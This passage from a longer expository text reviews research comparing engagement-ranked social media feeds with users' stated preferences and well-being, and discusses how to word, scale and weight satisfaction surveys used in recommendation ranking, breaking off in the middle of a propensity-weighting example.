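The model shows that a gap is possible, but finding out whether a real feed has one takes data. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which timeline each came from.

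For each tweet, participants reported how it made them feel and answered yes, no or indifferent when asked whether, when using Twitter, they wanted "to be shown tweets like" it. In the supplement to a 2023 preprint, Milli and colleagues report that people could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 sets of answers, and that an average of 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both timelines.

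Overall, people wanted the tweets from the engagement ranking very slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the engagement ranking's political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. A standard deviation here measures how much users' average answers varied in the chronological timeline. Experiments inside Twitter had already shown that the engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform than chronological order does. That extra time came with almost no increase in how much people said they wanted the tweets overall, and with a decrease for political tweets.

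Participants' reports of their emotions come closer to experienced utility than their answers about wanting similar tweets, which concern a choice. The emotional effects were mixed. The engagement ranking made readers angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations), more anxious (0.12) and sadder (0.09), but also happier (0.12). Milli and colleagues had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and people might be more likely to return to a feed that lifts their mood. This was the only one of their five hypotheses that the data did not support. For political tweets, the ranking's main effect was to make readers angrier, by 0.37 standard deviations.

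The researchers then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by stated preference. They kept the ten tweets each person rated highest out of about twenty, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed showed tweets that expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and it made readers happier. Its tweets were also less partisan and less hostile toward the other political side.

Nearly all of the drop in partisanship, however, came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while the share of tweets attacking the other side stayed roughly the same. Ranking by people's considered answers might therefore produce a calmer feed with fewer opposing views. Milli and colleagues contrast this with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which engagement ranking increased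 exposure to people of the user's own race or religion and ranking by stated preference reduced it. On reflection, people may endorse favouring their own political side.

Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility toward the other side, the simulated feed contained far less of that hostility and did not show users more tweets from their own side. The feed was drawn from a pool of about twenty tweets, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil posts by opponents that users would be glad to see.

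The gap on political tweets could have other explanations. Some people may be embarrassed to say that they want angry tweets. Participants also had to consider every tweet, including ones they might have scrolled past at home, and they may have been tired after half an hour of questions. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users. The chronological timeline also isn't a neutral standard, since Twitter's earlier recommendations had helped determine whom people followed.

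A disagreement between clicks and survey answers doesn't show that the answers are right. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points out that people often know what they prefer without knowing why, and that asking them can't fully replace watching what they do. It recommends that platforms predict a wider range of signals, including self-reports.

### Stated values and the posts X promotes

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of X, compared the feed with users' basic values rather than their opinions about individual tweets. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users whose ethnicity, gender and party matched national proportions. They measured how important each person considered 19 values, such as tradition, caring and societal security. A language model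 labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts each person followed, so the researchers could estimate which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed.

People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The average rank correlation between a person's own values and those in posts from the accounts they followed was 0.30, where 1 means an identical order. But the correlation with the values that X's ranking promoted was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A preregistered replication also found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). The evidence that X's ranking runs against users' values is therefore stronger for Democrats than for Republicans.

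Epstein and colleagues measured neither decision utility nor experienced utility. Someone who values caring highly may not want a feed full of posts about it, and might go to X for jokes or football. Still, the correlations fit the political results from 2023, since in both studies the ranking favoured material that clashed with what many users said when asked.

The same researchers also looked at what participants did in the 24 hours after the feed was collected. The values in posts that people liked or reposted correlated with their own values, with averages between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on party and action. For replies, the average correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Only 6.8% of the recorded actions were replies, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that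 Democrats argue with posts they dislike, and that X's ranking system responds by showing them more posts of that kind.

If they are right, a platform might close part of the gap without a survey by giving less weight to replies. The evidence for this is still limited to 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say that testing the explanation would take an experiment. A field experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues describe, gives some reason to think that such changes need not reduce engagement much. On Twitter, giving a lower rank to posts that were very hostile toward political opponents did not reduce how much people liked and shared.

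### Articles people enjoyed and articles that left them better off

The audits compared existing feeds, but Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommenders and randomly assigned people to them in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. In a training study, 898 people looked at 52 social media posts of news articles and rated how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers used these ratings to train one set of models to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

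In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated 42 of the posts, and each then received a recommendation for one of the ten remaining articles. This was either the article the models predicted the person would most actually want to read, the one they predicted the person would most ideally want to read, or a random one. Participants could accept the recommended article or take a random one from the ten. Whatever they chose, everyone then read the recommended article and answered questions about it. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations would have differed.

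| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it (1–7) | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The result is awkward for anyone who wants to use surveys to measure experienced utility. Enjoyment was the closest thing to it in this experiment, and it agreed with choice. People more often chose the article they actually wanted, and they enjoyed it more. They rated the ideal recommendation higher on whether reading had left them better off and whether their time was well spent, but these are judgements about the article's worth. Asking "Was this worth your time?" would have changed which articles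 a platform recommended, while asking "Did you enjoy this?" would have led to much the same recommendations as counting clicks.

The ideal models were more likely to recommend an article of personal finance tips, while the actual models were more likely to recommend one about a paternity scandal. People may have felt obliged to say the finance tips did them good, and Khambatta and colleagues didn't check whether they later saved any money. Participants were also willing to pay more for the ideal recommendations and slightly more inclined to use them again. But they stated these intentions after a single article, which is weak evidence of what people would do with a real app.

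The choice of articles probably exaggerated the gap, because Khambatta and colleagues picked the ten candidates partly for the large differences between people's actual and ideal ratings of them. Even so, in the training sample the two sets of models would have recommended the same article to about half of the participants, so changing the target would not have benefited them.

Some people in the training sample would have received different articles under the two kinds of recommendation. For them, on a 100-point scale, the ideal recommendation scored only 4 points lower than the actual one on how much they actually wanted to read it, and 15 points higher on how much they ideally wanted to. The 4-point loss could be larger with a different set of articles, if the ones people ideally wanted to read were dull.

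### What people want in exchange for leaving Facebook

Studies of single items can't show whether someone would be happier without the platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested this for Facebook by paying randomly chosen users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They compared the price people put on Facebook, which reflects its decision utility, with their self-reported well-being.

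People who gave up Facebook reported higher well-being, though they should have felt worse if the price they put on it reflected how it made them feel. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socializing with friends and family. After the experiment ended, they used Facebook much less and put a lower price on it than before. Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual way of valuing a free service, by what people would want in return for losing it, may overstate what it is worth to them.

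A larger follow-up, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025), found that leaving either platform has a small emotional benefit. Its two experiments, run before the 2020 US election, compared people who left a platform for six weeks with people who left for only the first week. Those who stayed off Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who stayed off Instagram scored 0.041 better. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.060 would move a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd.

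The rise in well-being after people left Facebook doesn't prove that they had been wrong to want money for leaving. They may use it to keep up with events or friends, whether or not that makes them happier, and those who left knew less about the news. Kahneman's later view raises the same difficulty, since people may care about things other than how they feel. Participants wanted less money for leaving afterwards, which could mean that they had learned something about life without Facebook, or only that they had lost a habit. They also knew whether they had left, so their expectations may have affected their answers. Both rounds of experiments took place just before an election, when feeds may be more upsetting than usual.

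The experiments also can't show whether a feed ranked by survey answers would have been better for users than the one they left, because participants gave up everything on the platform at once, including their friends' photos and their groups.

### What people would pay for everyone to leave

Someone who quits Facebook alone still lives among people who use it, so the price they ask for quitting may include compensation for missing out. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) separated that compensation from the rest of the price by asking American college students about quitting alone and about quitting together.

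The method gave students a reason to answer honestly. Each student responded to a series of offers to deactivate an account for four weeks, which narrowed down the lowest payment they would accept. A computer had set the real offer separately. If it was higher than the student's minimum, a student selected for the study would receive the full offer, so nobody could raise their payment by exaggerating. The researchers then asked what payment the student would need if all the other participating students at the university had also been asked to deactivate for pay. Finally, they offered a choice between leaving things as they were and having every participating student deactivate, including the person answering. Here the price could be negative, meaning the student would pay to make it happen.

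In the November 2024 version of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues report these averages for 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Price to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Price to leave when other students have been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Price for everyone to leave | −$24 | −$6 |

The prices students put on leaving by themselves are roughly in line with earlier estimates for Facebook, including those of Allcott and colleagues. But 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave. Including students who didn't use TikTok raised the average amount students would have paid for the campus to go without it to $43, according to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

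Bursztyn and colleagues explain the reversal with two measures of value. Individual surplus is the value to a user of using the product when everyone else keeps using it either way. Market surplus is the value to a user of using the product compared with a world in which nobody does. The difference is the cost of not using the product when others do. The average prices imply that this cost is about $79 for TikTok (the difference between −$24 and $55) and about $53 for Instagram. These figures are approximate because a student's friends at other universities would have kept their accounts. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed on a platform they would rather see disappear, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

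Students might instead have disliked technology companies, or been annoyed that other people are always on their phones. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with 272 users of navigation apps such as Google Maps. The average value was lower when everyone would lose the apps together, but it remained large and positive. A general dislike of technology companies would presumably have affected how people valued those apps too. A dislike of other people's social media habits in particular is harder to rule out.

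The averages cover only the users who agreed to take part in the deactivation study, 57% of those on TikTok and 46% of those on Instagram. Those who refused may value the platforms more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. On average, students thought the campus-wide Instagram deactivation had about a 45% chance of happening. Those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more for it, so the study probably understates how much students would pay for a deactivation they were sure would happen.

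All three prices measure decision utility. None of the students had yet lived on a campus without TikTok, so their answers depended on predicting what it would be like. The gap is between two choices with different alternatives, so it can arise without impulsiveness or faulty memory. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people open an app only when they expect the session to be worth more than the alternative. A student in this trap can meet that condition every evening, because other people's use of TikTok has made the alternative worse.

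A survey about individual videos would not detect this problem. A student might truthfully give every video five stars and still pay to have TikTok gone from campus. A survey about the platform as a whole could reveal the problem, but ranking the videos better would not solve it.

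## Writing the question and reading the answers

In the news experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, people enjoyed one set of recommended articles more but thought another set was a better use of their time. So a platform that surveys its users has to choose what to ask and how to turn the answers into numbers, and either choice can change which videos rank highest.

### What the common questions ask

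The table compares questions that platforms have asked about single items. The questions about time, interests and returning come from *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Meta ran three surveys on a video feed in 18 countries.

| Question | Who has used it | What the answer reports |
|---|---|---|
| "How much did you want to see this story in your News Feed?" | Facebook, 2016 | A preference about what to be shown |
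| "Was this video worth your time?" | Meta's researchers; Facebook has asked it about posts since 2019 | A verdict on the time spent |
| A rating of one to five stars | YouTube | A verdict, by whatever standard the viewer picks |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | Facebook Reels | A comparison with the viewer's own tastes |
| How likely or unlikely are you to return to the platform "to view more posts like this"? | Meta's researchers | A forecast of the viewer's own behaviour |
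| Whether a post is inspirational | Facebook, in tests from 2021 | One particular effect on the viewer |
| "Is this kind of post good for the world?" | Facebook, 2020 | A judgement about effects on other people |
| "Does this post make you angry?" | Unnamed platforms | A feeling |

Only the last question asks directly about a feeling, and it covers a single emotion. The two verdicts come closest to measuring remembered utility, though neither measures only that.

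Asking whether a video was "worth your time" requires viewers to compare it with whatever else they might have done, which is the W in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. A viewer may say no about a funny video watched at two in the morning and yes about a distressing news report. Star ratings don't specify what to rate, so one viewer may rate their enjoyment and another the video's accuracy. YouTube tries to find out what viewers meant by asking those who give one or two stars why they rated the video so low, and those who give four or five whether it was inspirational or meaningful. "Are you satisfied with this video?" is more specific than a star rating, but the answer depends on what the viewer expected, so someone who expected little may be satisfied with a video that would disappoint a fan.

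A video can match a person's interests and still be bad. A railway enthusiast might say that a dull film about trains matches their interests "a great deal". Meta argues that a true match includes the audio, production style and mood as well as the topic. But Facebook's survey question doesn't mention these, so some people probably think only of the topic.

The question about returning is the furthest from experienced utility. Bakhshi and colleagues based it on the theory of planned behaviour, in which people's intentions strongly predict what they do. The question suits a company that wants people to come back, but a user who can't stop watching clips they later regret could truthfully answer "very likely".

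Whether a post is "inspirational" depends partly on what the person does after putting the phone down. Gupta's example is a photo of a national park that gets someone to spend more time in nature. A survey taken right after viewing can record that the person felt inspired, but not whether they later spent more time in nature.

A question about whether a post is "good for the world" is barely about the person answering. Someone can enjoy a cruel joke and still think it does harm. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis in which the posts with the greatest reach drew fewer "good for the world" answers than average and more "bad for the world" ones. Gizmodo reported that in November 2020 Facebook circulated the results of a test in which it reduced the reach of posts that users called "bad for the world".

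The three questions that Bakhshi and colleagues tested overlap but aren't interchangeable. They averaged each user's answers within a type of content and correlated the averages from different surveys. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about time and 0.58 with answers about interests. Intention to return correlated more strongly with time well spent for videos about motivation, learning and do-it-yourself projects (0.69, against 0.55 for interests), but more strongly with interests for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion (0.65, against 0.51 for time). These correlations compare users' averages, so they don't measure how often two questions would disagree about a particular video, which is what matters for ranking.

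### Small changes in wording

At the workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, staff from several platforms said that users often answer quite differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would anger other people. The staff had seen a similar gap between asking users whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world. Survey researchers have long asked about other people to avoid certain biases, such as reluctance to admit something about oneself.

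A drawback of the indirect question is that the answer depends on what the user believes about other people. A football fan whose team has just won may be delighted by a post about the match and still correctly say that it would make people angry. That answer doesn't measure the fan's own experience, though it may predict how the post will affect the other team's supporters. Several platforms also tested wordings to find questions whose answers agreed with the quality measures they already used, so the question a platform chose is not necessarily the one that best captures what users felt.

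Workshop participants complained, more basically, that it is hard to get any answer other than a four or a five on a five-point scale. They gave "worth your time" as an example of a bar set too low. In practice it doesn't separate posts that were somewhat worth someone's time from those that were very much worth it. Length may be part of the reason, since almost any fifteen-second clip might seem worth the time.

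A survey is much less informative when most answers bunch at the top of the scale. Suppose 92% of the answers about one video are fours or fives, compared with 90% for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a platform would need about 3,200 answers for each video, which most videos will never get. If a more demanding question drew high answers from 50% of respondents for one video and 35% for the other, about 170 answers each would be enough. Bunching can also make a model that predicts survey answers look better than it is. If nine answers in ten are high, a model that predicts a high answer for every video will be right 90% of the time, even though it can't distinguish one video from another.

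### Stronger options and cognitive interviews

One remedy is to make the top of the scale harder to reach. Cunningham and colleagues describe a YouTube survey from 2018 with the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". A viewer who thinks a video is merely good has to choose the second-lowest answer, which leaves three higher answers to distinguish better videos.

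This scale has only one negative option, so a video that bored people and a video that disgusted them would get the same answer. The labels also change what a number means. "Good" is a two on YouTube's scale, but the same viewer might have given the video four stars on an unlabelled one. A platform that rewrites its answer options therefore can't compare the new averages with the old ones.

"Worth your time" can also be asked as a matter of degree. Bakhshi and colleagues used the answers "completely", "mostly", "somewhat", "barely" and "not at all", which at least let people distinguish "somewhat" from something stronger.

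Stronger options don't help if people misunderstand the question. Survey designers check for this with cognitive interviews, in which a few people answer the draft question while an interviewer finds out how they arrive at their answers. *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026), which presents a questionnaire about chance discoveries, describes the two main techniques. In think-aloud, people say what they are reading, how they understand it and how they reach an answer. In probing, the interviewer asks follow-up questions, such as whether an item was difficult after someone takes a long pause. Some researchers use these interviews only to document how people interpret the items. The Serendiptionnaire interviews aimed to bring those interpretations into line with the intended concept, and they deliberately included people with different levels of English and education.

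Bakhshi and colleagues interviewed eight people for about half an hour each on the question about returning. They asked each person what the question meant, which content they had in mind, how they had decided on a rating, and whether it was easy to choose from the options. They report that seven of the eight consistently told this question apart from the ones about interests and time.

Methodologists consider five to twelve interviews enough to find most comprehension problems. But all eight participants lived in the United States, and the survey then ran in 18 countries. The researchers checked the translations by having them translated back. This can catch a word whose meaning has changed, but it can't show whether people in two countries need to be equally confident before they choose "very likely" over "likely".

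### Why the same video gets different answers

People who felt the same about a video can give different answers even to a question that everyone understands, partly because of what surrounds the question. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to running feed experiments, warns that people who answer a survey inside a feed have just seen the posts above it and may be influenced by others on the screen. An average video may look good after three dull ones. Asking at random positions in the feed spreads this influence across the answers but doesn't remove it, because the ranking determines which posts are nearby.

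People's standards can also change. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants designed a feed for themselves, either through an interview about what they wanted or manually in a structured form. They then rated posts from the new feed and a baseline feed together. Interviewed participants became stricter raters, which the researchers could detect because everyone also rated baseline posts. After allowing for this, posts in the interview-based feeds were 1.28 times as likely as baseline posts to get a higher rating. Approval rates were 56% for the interview-based feeds and 50% for the baseline. The manual method made no detectable difference.

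If the researchers had compared only the new feeds, the stricter ratings would have hidden part of the benefit. A platform could make the same mistake if its users came to expect more after their feed improved. Their ratings might gradually return to the old level even though the feed was still better.

Other answers contain little information because some people tap whatever is nearest to make the survey go away. These taps distort the share of rare answers the most. Suppose 2% of viewers would honestly give a video one star on a five-star scale, and one answer in ten is a random tap. Honest one-star ratings then make up 1.8% of all answers and random ones another 2%, so more than half of the one-star ratings are random.

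Bakhshi and colleagues randomized the order of the options so that people who always tap the first one would not bias the results, and they let everyone skip the survey. Neither measure stops people from answering to look good. "Inspirational" and "worth your time" seem more open to that problem than "funny", because some answers flatter the respondent more than others.

### Measuring how people use the scale

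Some people simply give higher numbers than others. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured this habit with calibration questions, whose true answer should be the same for everyone. In one set, people rated the darkness of three shaded circles on a slider from 0 to 100. If one person rates a grey circle 60 and another rates it 75, they probably use the slider differently. In other questions, people read vignettes, which are short descriptions of an invented person, and rated that person's well-being.

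The researchers put 18 calibration questions to 3,358 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online tasks, and also asked them about their own lives. People who gave high numbers on the calibration questions tended to give high numbers for their own well-being. People who spread their answers widely on one set of questions did so on the other. Apart from random error, two numbers were enough to describe each person:

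answer = shifter + stretcher × answer on a common scale

The shifter raises or lowers everything a person reports, and the stretcher sets how much of the scale they use. In a made-up case, Ana has a shifter of 0 and a stretcher of 1, while Ben has a shifter of 30 and a stretcher of 0.5. Both give 60 to a video at 60 on the common scale, but Ana gives 80 to a video at 80 and Ben gives it 70, although they liked it equally.

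Researchers often correct for such habits by subtracting each person's average, but this only adjusts for people who rate everything higher or lower. Ana's answers would still fall 10 points above or below her average, and Ben's only 5. Dividing by each person's spread would fix that, but these corrections would also erase real differences, because someone whose feed is consistently excellent would look the same as someone whose feed is consistently poor.

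Adjusting for scale use barely changed how life satisfaction varied with age, income and other characteristics. It changed several of the corresponding results for anxiety, because people's habits differed more in the part of the scale where answers about anxiety fell. Removing scale use and random error reduced the variance in reported well-being by more than half. The habits were also fairly stable. Over about seven weeks, nearly 90% of the variation in the stretcher persisted, but only about half of the variation in the shifter did, so moods and other passing influences may affect the shifter.

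The method would be hard to use in a feed. With only a few calibration questions per person, the estimates for individuals are biased and noisy, so Benjamin and colleagues estimate averages and other statistics for groups instead. A platform could calibrate a separate panel and apply a correction by age or country, but this would miss most of the variation in scale use, which lies within demographic groups. The circles capture only the habits that people carry from one kind of question to another, which account for about three fifths of the differences. Vignettes can capture habits specific to well-being, but people may fill in missing details from their own lives or differ in how much they sympathize with the invented person.

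How much these rating habits matter depends on what the platform compares. In an A/B test, random assignment should put about as many generous raters in one group as in the other, unless one version changes how people rate. Within one person's feed, a generous habit adds the same amount to every predicted rating, so it doesn't change the order. A habit of using more of the scale does affect the order when the ranking score adds predicted ratings to predicted likes and replies. Ana's ratings vary more than Ben's, so they will count for more in her feed than his do in his. The risk is greatest when a platform compares videos that different people rated. If cooking fans are generous raters, cooking videos will look better than they are.

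### Whether averages can be compared

Even if everyone used the scale in the same way, nobody would know whether the step from three to four represents the same increase in satisfaction as the step from four to five. The answers are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but no distances. Averaging them treats them as cardinal, with every step the same size.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argued that ordinal answers can almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average. The usual statistical method assumes that happiness follows a bell curve and that people's answers depend on which thresholds their happiness has passed. It then estimates each group's average and spread from the share of people choosing each answer. But the bell curve is only a convention. If the top of the happiness scale were more stretched out than the curve implies,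 and the thresholds were stretched with it, each person would still give the same answer as before, but the comparison of averages could change.

Take two groups whose happiness follows bell curves. Group A has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Group B has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. A is happier on average. Now suppose that a person whom the curve places at x really has happiness e<sup>x</sup>. This keeps everyone in the same order, and for a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the average of e<sup>x</sup> is:

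e<sup>m + s²/2</sup>

Group A's average becomes e<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 4.48, and group B's becomes e<sup>1.52</sup>, or about 4.57. B now has the higher average because it has more people at the top of the scale, where the stretching has the most effect. If the group with the higher original average also had the wider spread, stretching the bottom of the scale could reverse the result. Some stretching of this kind will reverse any such comparison unless the two spreads are exactly equal.

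Bond and Lang applied the argument to nine prominent areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results in all of them, using transformations they considered plausible. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales* notes that the affected results include the well-known finding that marriage makes people happier. Bond and Lang also tested whether people use the same rule to turn an inner state into an answer, called a reporting function, and consistently rejected the idea.

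*A Happy Probability* (2024) replies that this sets the wrong standard. Scales may not be exactly cardinal, but researchers should ask how close they come and whether the error matters in practice.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether satisfaction ratings predict later events in people's lives. They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for 20 to 34 years. They compared people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year with whether they had moved house, separated, changed job or gone into hospital by the next. In 9 of the 12 combinations of country and outcome, a single satisfaction rating predicted the event better than a combined set of social and economic variables, including income, education and marital status.

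The differences between the models were often small. For moving house in Britain, the model using the satisfaction rating explained 17.7% of the variation, and the one using the other variables explained 17.3%. Still, a single subjective rating did about as well as a long list of facts. The chance of leaving also fell in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rose, most clearly in the range where most people's answers lay. Separation from a partner was the main exception.

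These results are good evidence that the ratings contain real information, but they only partly answer Bond and Lang. A straight-line relationship between ratings and the chance of leaving shows that the steps on the scale are equal only if the chance of leaving rises evenly with dissatisfaction, an assumption nobody can check. The main models also compared people with themselves in other years, so they don't show that one person's seven represents the same satisfaction as another's. Bakhshi and colleagues ran a similar check on their three questions, testing whether the answers helped predict a return to the platform the next day. Only the question about returning improved the prediction.

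Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested how easily Bond and Lang's reversals happen. They devised a measure of how unevenly people space the answers on a scale, from 0 for equal steps to 1 for the most unequal. In their own experiment, people departed only mildly from equal steps. Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 3,430 main estimates from 73 published papers on well-being. If they allowed any spacing that kept the answers in order, they could reverse the direction of about 60% of the results. If they allowed only departures no larger than the upper bound from their experiment, the share fell to about 20%.

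About 94% of the results originally significant at the 0.1% level remained significant at the 5% level whatever the spacing. Results that had only just reached significance were fragile even under small changes in the spacing. The sizes of effects were less robust than their directions. For example, the estimated effect of unemployment relative to that of income could change tenfold under plausible spacings.

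This is a bigger problem for platforms when they set weights than when they choose between two versions of a feed. An A/B test with a large, clear difference in ratings will probably identify the better version. But to set the weights in a ranking score, a platform has to decide how much satisfaction to give up for another reply or another minute of viewing, and that depends on the size of the steps.

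Two other approaches avoid some of the difficulty. One is to compare medians, whose order stays the same however an analyst spaces the scale, but when most answers are fours and fives, nearly every video will have a median of four or five. The other, a proposal by Liu and Netzer that Kaiser and Lepinteur also mention, is to use response times, which an app could easily record. People tend to answer faster when their feelings are further from the border between two options, so a quick "four" and a hesitant "four" may reflect different levels of satisfaction.

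### Where to draw the line

Platforms often avoid the question of how far apart the ratings are by splitting the scale in two. YouTube counted only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as valued watchtime, and Meta reduces its Reels survey answers to two values to simplify the modelling and reduce noise. A cut-off like YouTube's treats a four and a five as equal, and a three as no better than a one.

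In the made-up example below, two videos each have 100 answers.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 50 | 5 |
| Four stars | 5 | 75 |
| Three stars | 40 | 5 |
| Two stars | 5 | 5 |
| One star | 0 | 10 |
| **Mean rating** | **4.0** | **3.6** |
| **Share of fours and fives** | **55%** | **80%** |
| **Same share, leaving out threes** | **92%** | **84%** |

Half of A's viewers loved it and most of the rest were indifferent. Most of B's viewers liked it, but a few hated it. A has the higher mean rating, but B scores much higher if the platform uses the share of ratings that are fours or fives. If the platform excludes threes before calculating that share, A scores higher.

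Bakhshi and colleagues used the last rule to train their model. They coded fours and fives as positive and ones and twos as negative, and dropped the threes because including them made the model worse at telling positive answers from negative ones. This is unsurprising, since people in the middle are the hardest to classify, but it doesn't show that a platform should ignore them. Forty of A's hundred viewers were indifferent, and this rule discards their answers.

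Kaiser and Lepinteur prove when the choice of numbers can change which video has the higher average. An analyst compares the two videos at every cut-off: the share of fives, the share of fours and fives, and so on down the scale. If the same video is ahead at every cut-off, no spacing of the answers can reverse the comparison of averages. If the lead changes, some spacing will reverse it. Here A is ahead at every cut-off except four stars and above. If the step from three to four stars is three times as large as the others, so that the five answers are worth 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, A's average is 5.1 and B's is 5.2.

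Even when every cut-off gives the same result, the conclusion is only about the answers. Bond and Lang's objection still applies to conclusions about people's actual satisfaction, unless the analyst assumes that differences among people who gave the same answer don't outweigh the differences between answers.

A cut-off also makes the survey less informative for very generous or very strict raters, in a way that an average does not. If a user gives at least four stars to nearly everything, nearly every video will have a high predicted chance of passing a four-star cut-off, so the survey will hardly affect the order of that user's feed. The same is true of a user who rarely gives four or more. A cut-off at five would be more informative for the generous user, and a cut-off at three for the strict one.

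## Deciding whom to ask and correcting for those who do not answer

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the short-video app Kuaishou attaches a survey to about 0.5% of views and that viewers answer fewer than 2% of those surveys. That yields at most about one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, getting the 170 answers per video in the earlier example of a more demanding question would take 1.7 million views of each video.

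Having few survey answers matters less when estimating an average across the whole app, since 100 randomly chosen answers would give a rough but unbiased estimate. But people who answer can differ from people who don't, and the error this causes, called nonresponse bias, does not shrink as more answers come in.

### Where answers go missing

Users can't rate videos they never saw. A recommender mostly shows people videos they seem likely to enjoy, so a platform collects few answers about everything else. If a low predicted rating pushes a kind of video down the ranking, fewer people see it, and the platform gets fewer answers that could correct the prediction.

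Most videos people see come without a survey, because surveys interrupt viewing. *SAQRec*, a 2024 paper by Zhang, Shi and colleagues from Kuaishou and Renmin University, adds that the platform limits its surveys to particular users and items. The surveyed viewings may therefore be unrepresentative even if everyone replies.

People ignore most of the surveys they get. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Google, reports a response rate of about 2%. The people whose opinions a platform most needs may be especially hard to reach. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a research newsletter that sends subscribers a personalized selection of news. Many newsletter readers only skim the headlines, so their clicks don't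 show whether they are satisfied. The researchers wanted to fill that gap with short weekly surveys, but very few subscribers have engaged with them, and the team is considering incentives.

Users who have left the platform don't answer its surveys. Suppose 600 of an app's 1,000 users are satisfied, and then 200 of the dissatisfied ones quit. The share of satisfied users rises from 60% to 75%, although nobody's experience has improved. Retention figures would record the departures but not the reasons for them.

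### When the survey appears

Kuaishou shows its survey only after someone has watched at least seven seconds of a video or half of it. Li and colleagues want each answer to reflect a meaningful viewing experience. For any video longer than 14 seconds, viewers reach the seven-second mark first, so they can get the survey after seeing about 1% of a ten-minute video.

Kuaishou's rule leaves out most quick skips. Suppose 1,000 people start a 30-second video, and 300 of them swipe away within seven seconds. If asked, 20% of those 300 would say they were satisfied, compared with 80% of the other 700. The rule would give a satisfaction rate of 80%, while surveying viewers at random, as Meta's researchers have done, would give 62%.

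Google surveys users later to avoid interrupting a video. Christakopoulou and colleagues report that the company shows the surveys uniformly to all users and asks about an item sampled from the user's recent engagement history. That history presumably leaves out items the user scrolled past, so this method may miss many of the same rejections.

If a platform trains its survey prediction model only on people who stayed to watch a video, the model will tend to overrate videos that many people skip, because the recommender has to rank videos before anyone knows who will stay. It isn't obvious that the platform should also survey people who skip, since someone who left after one second can hardly judge the video and may be reacting only to its opening frame. The platform can partly correct for this overrating by predicting skips separately, because it records every skip.

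### Weighting each answer

Propensity weighting counts each answer in inverse proportion to the estimated chance of receiving it. In the made-up example below, a platform surveys 200 keen users and 800 casual ones. In truth, 90% of the keen users and 50% of the casual users are satisfied.

| | Keen users | Casual users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
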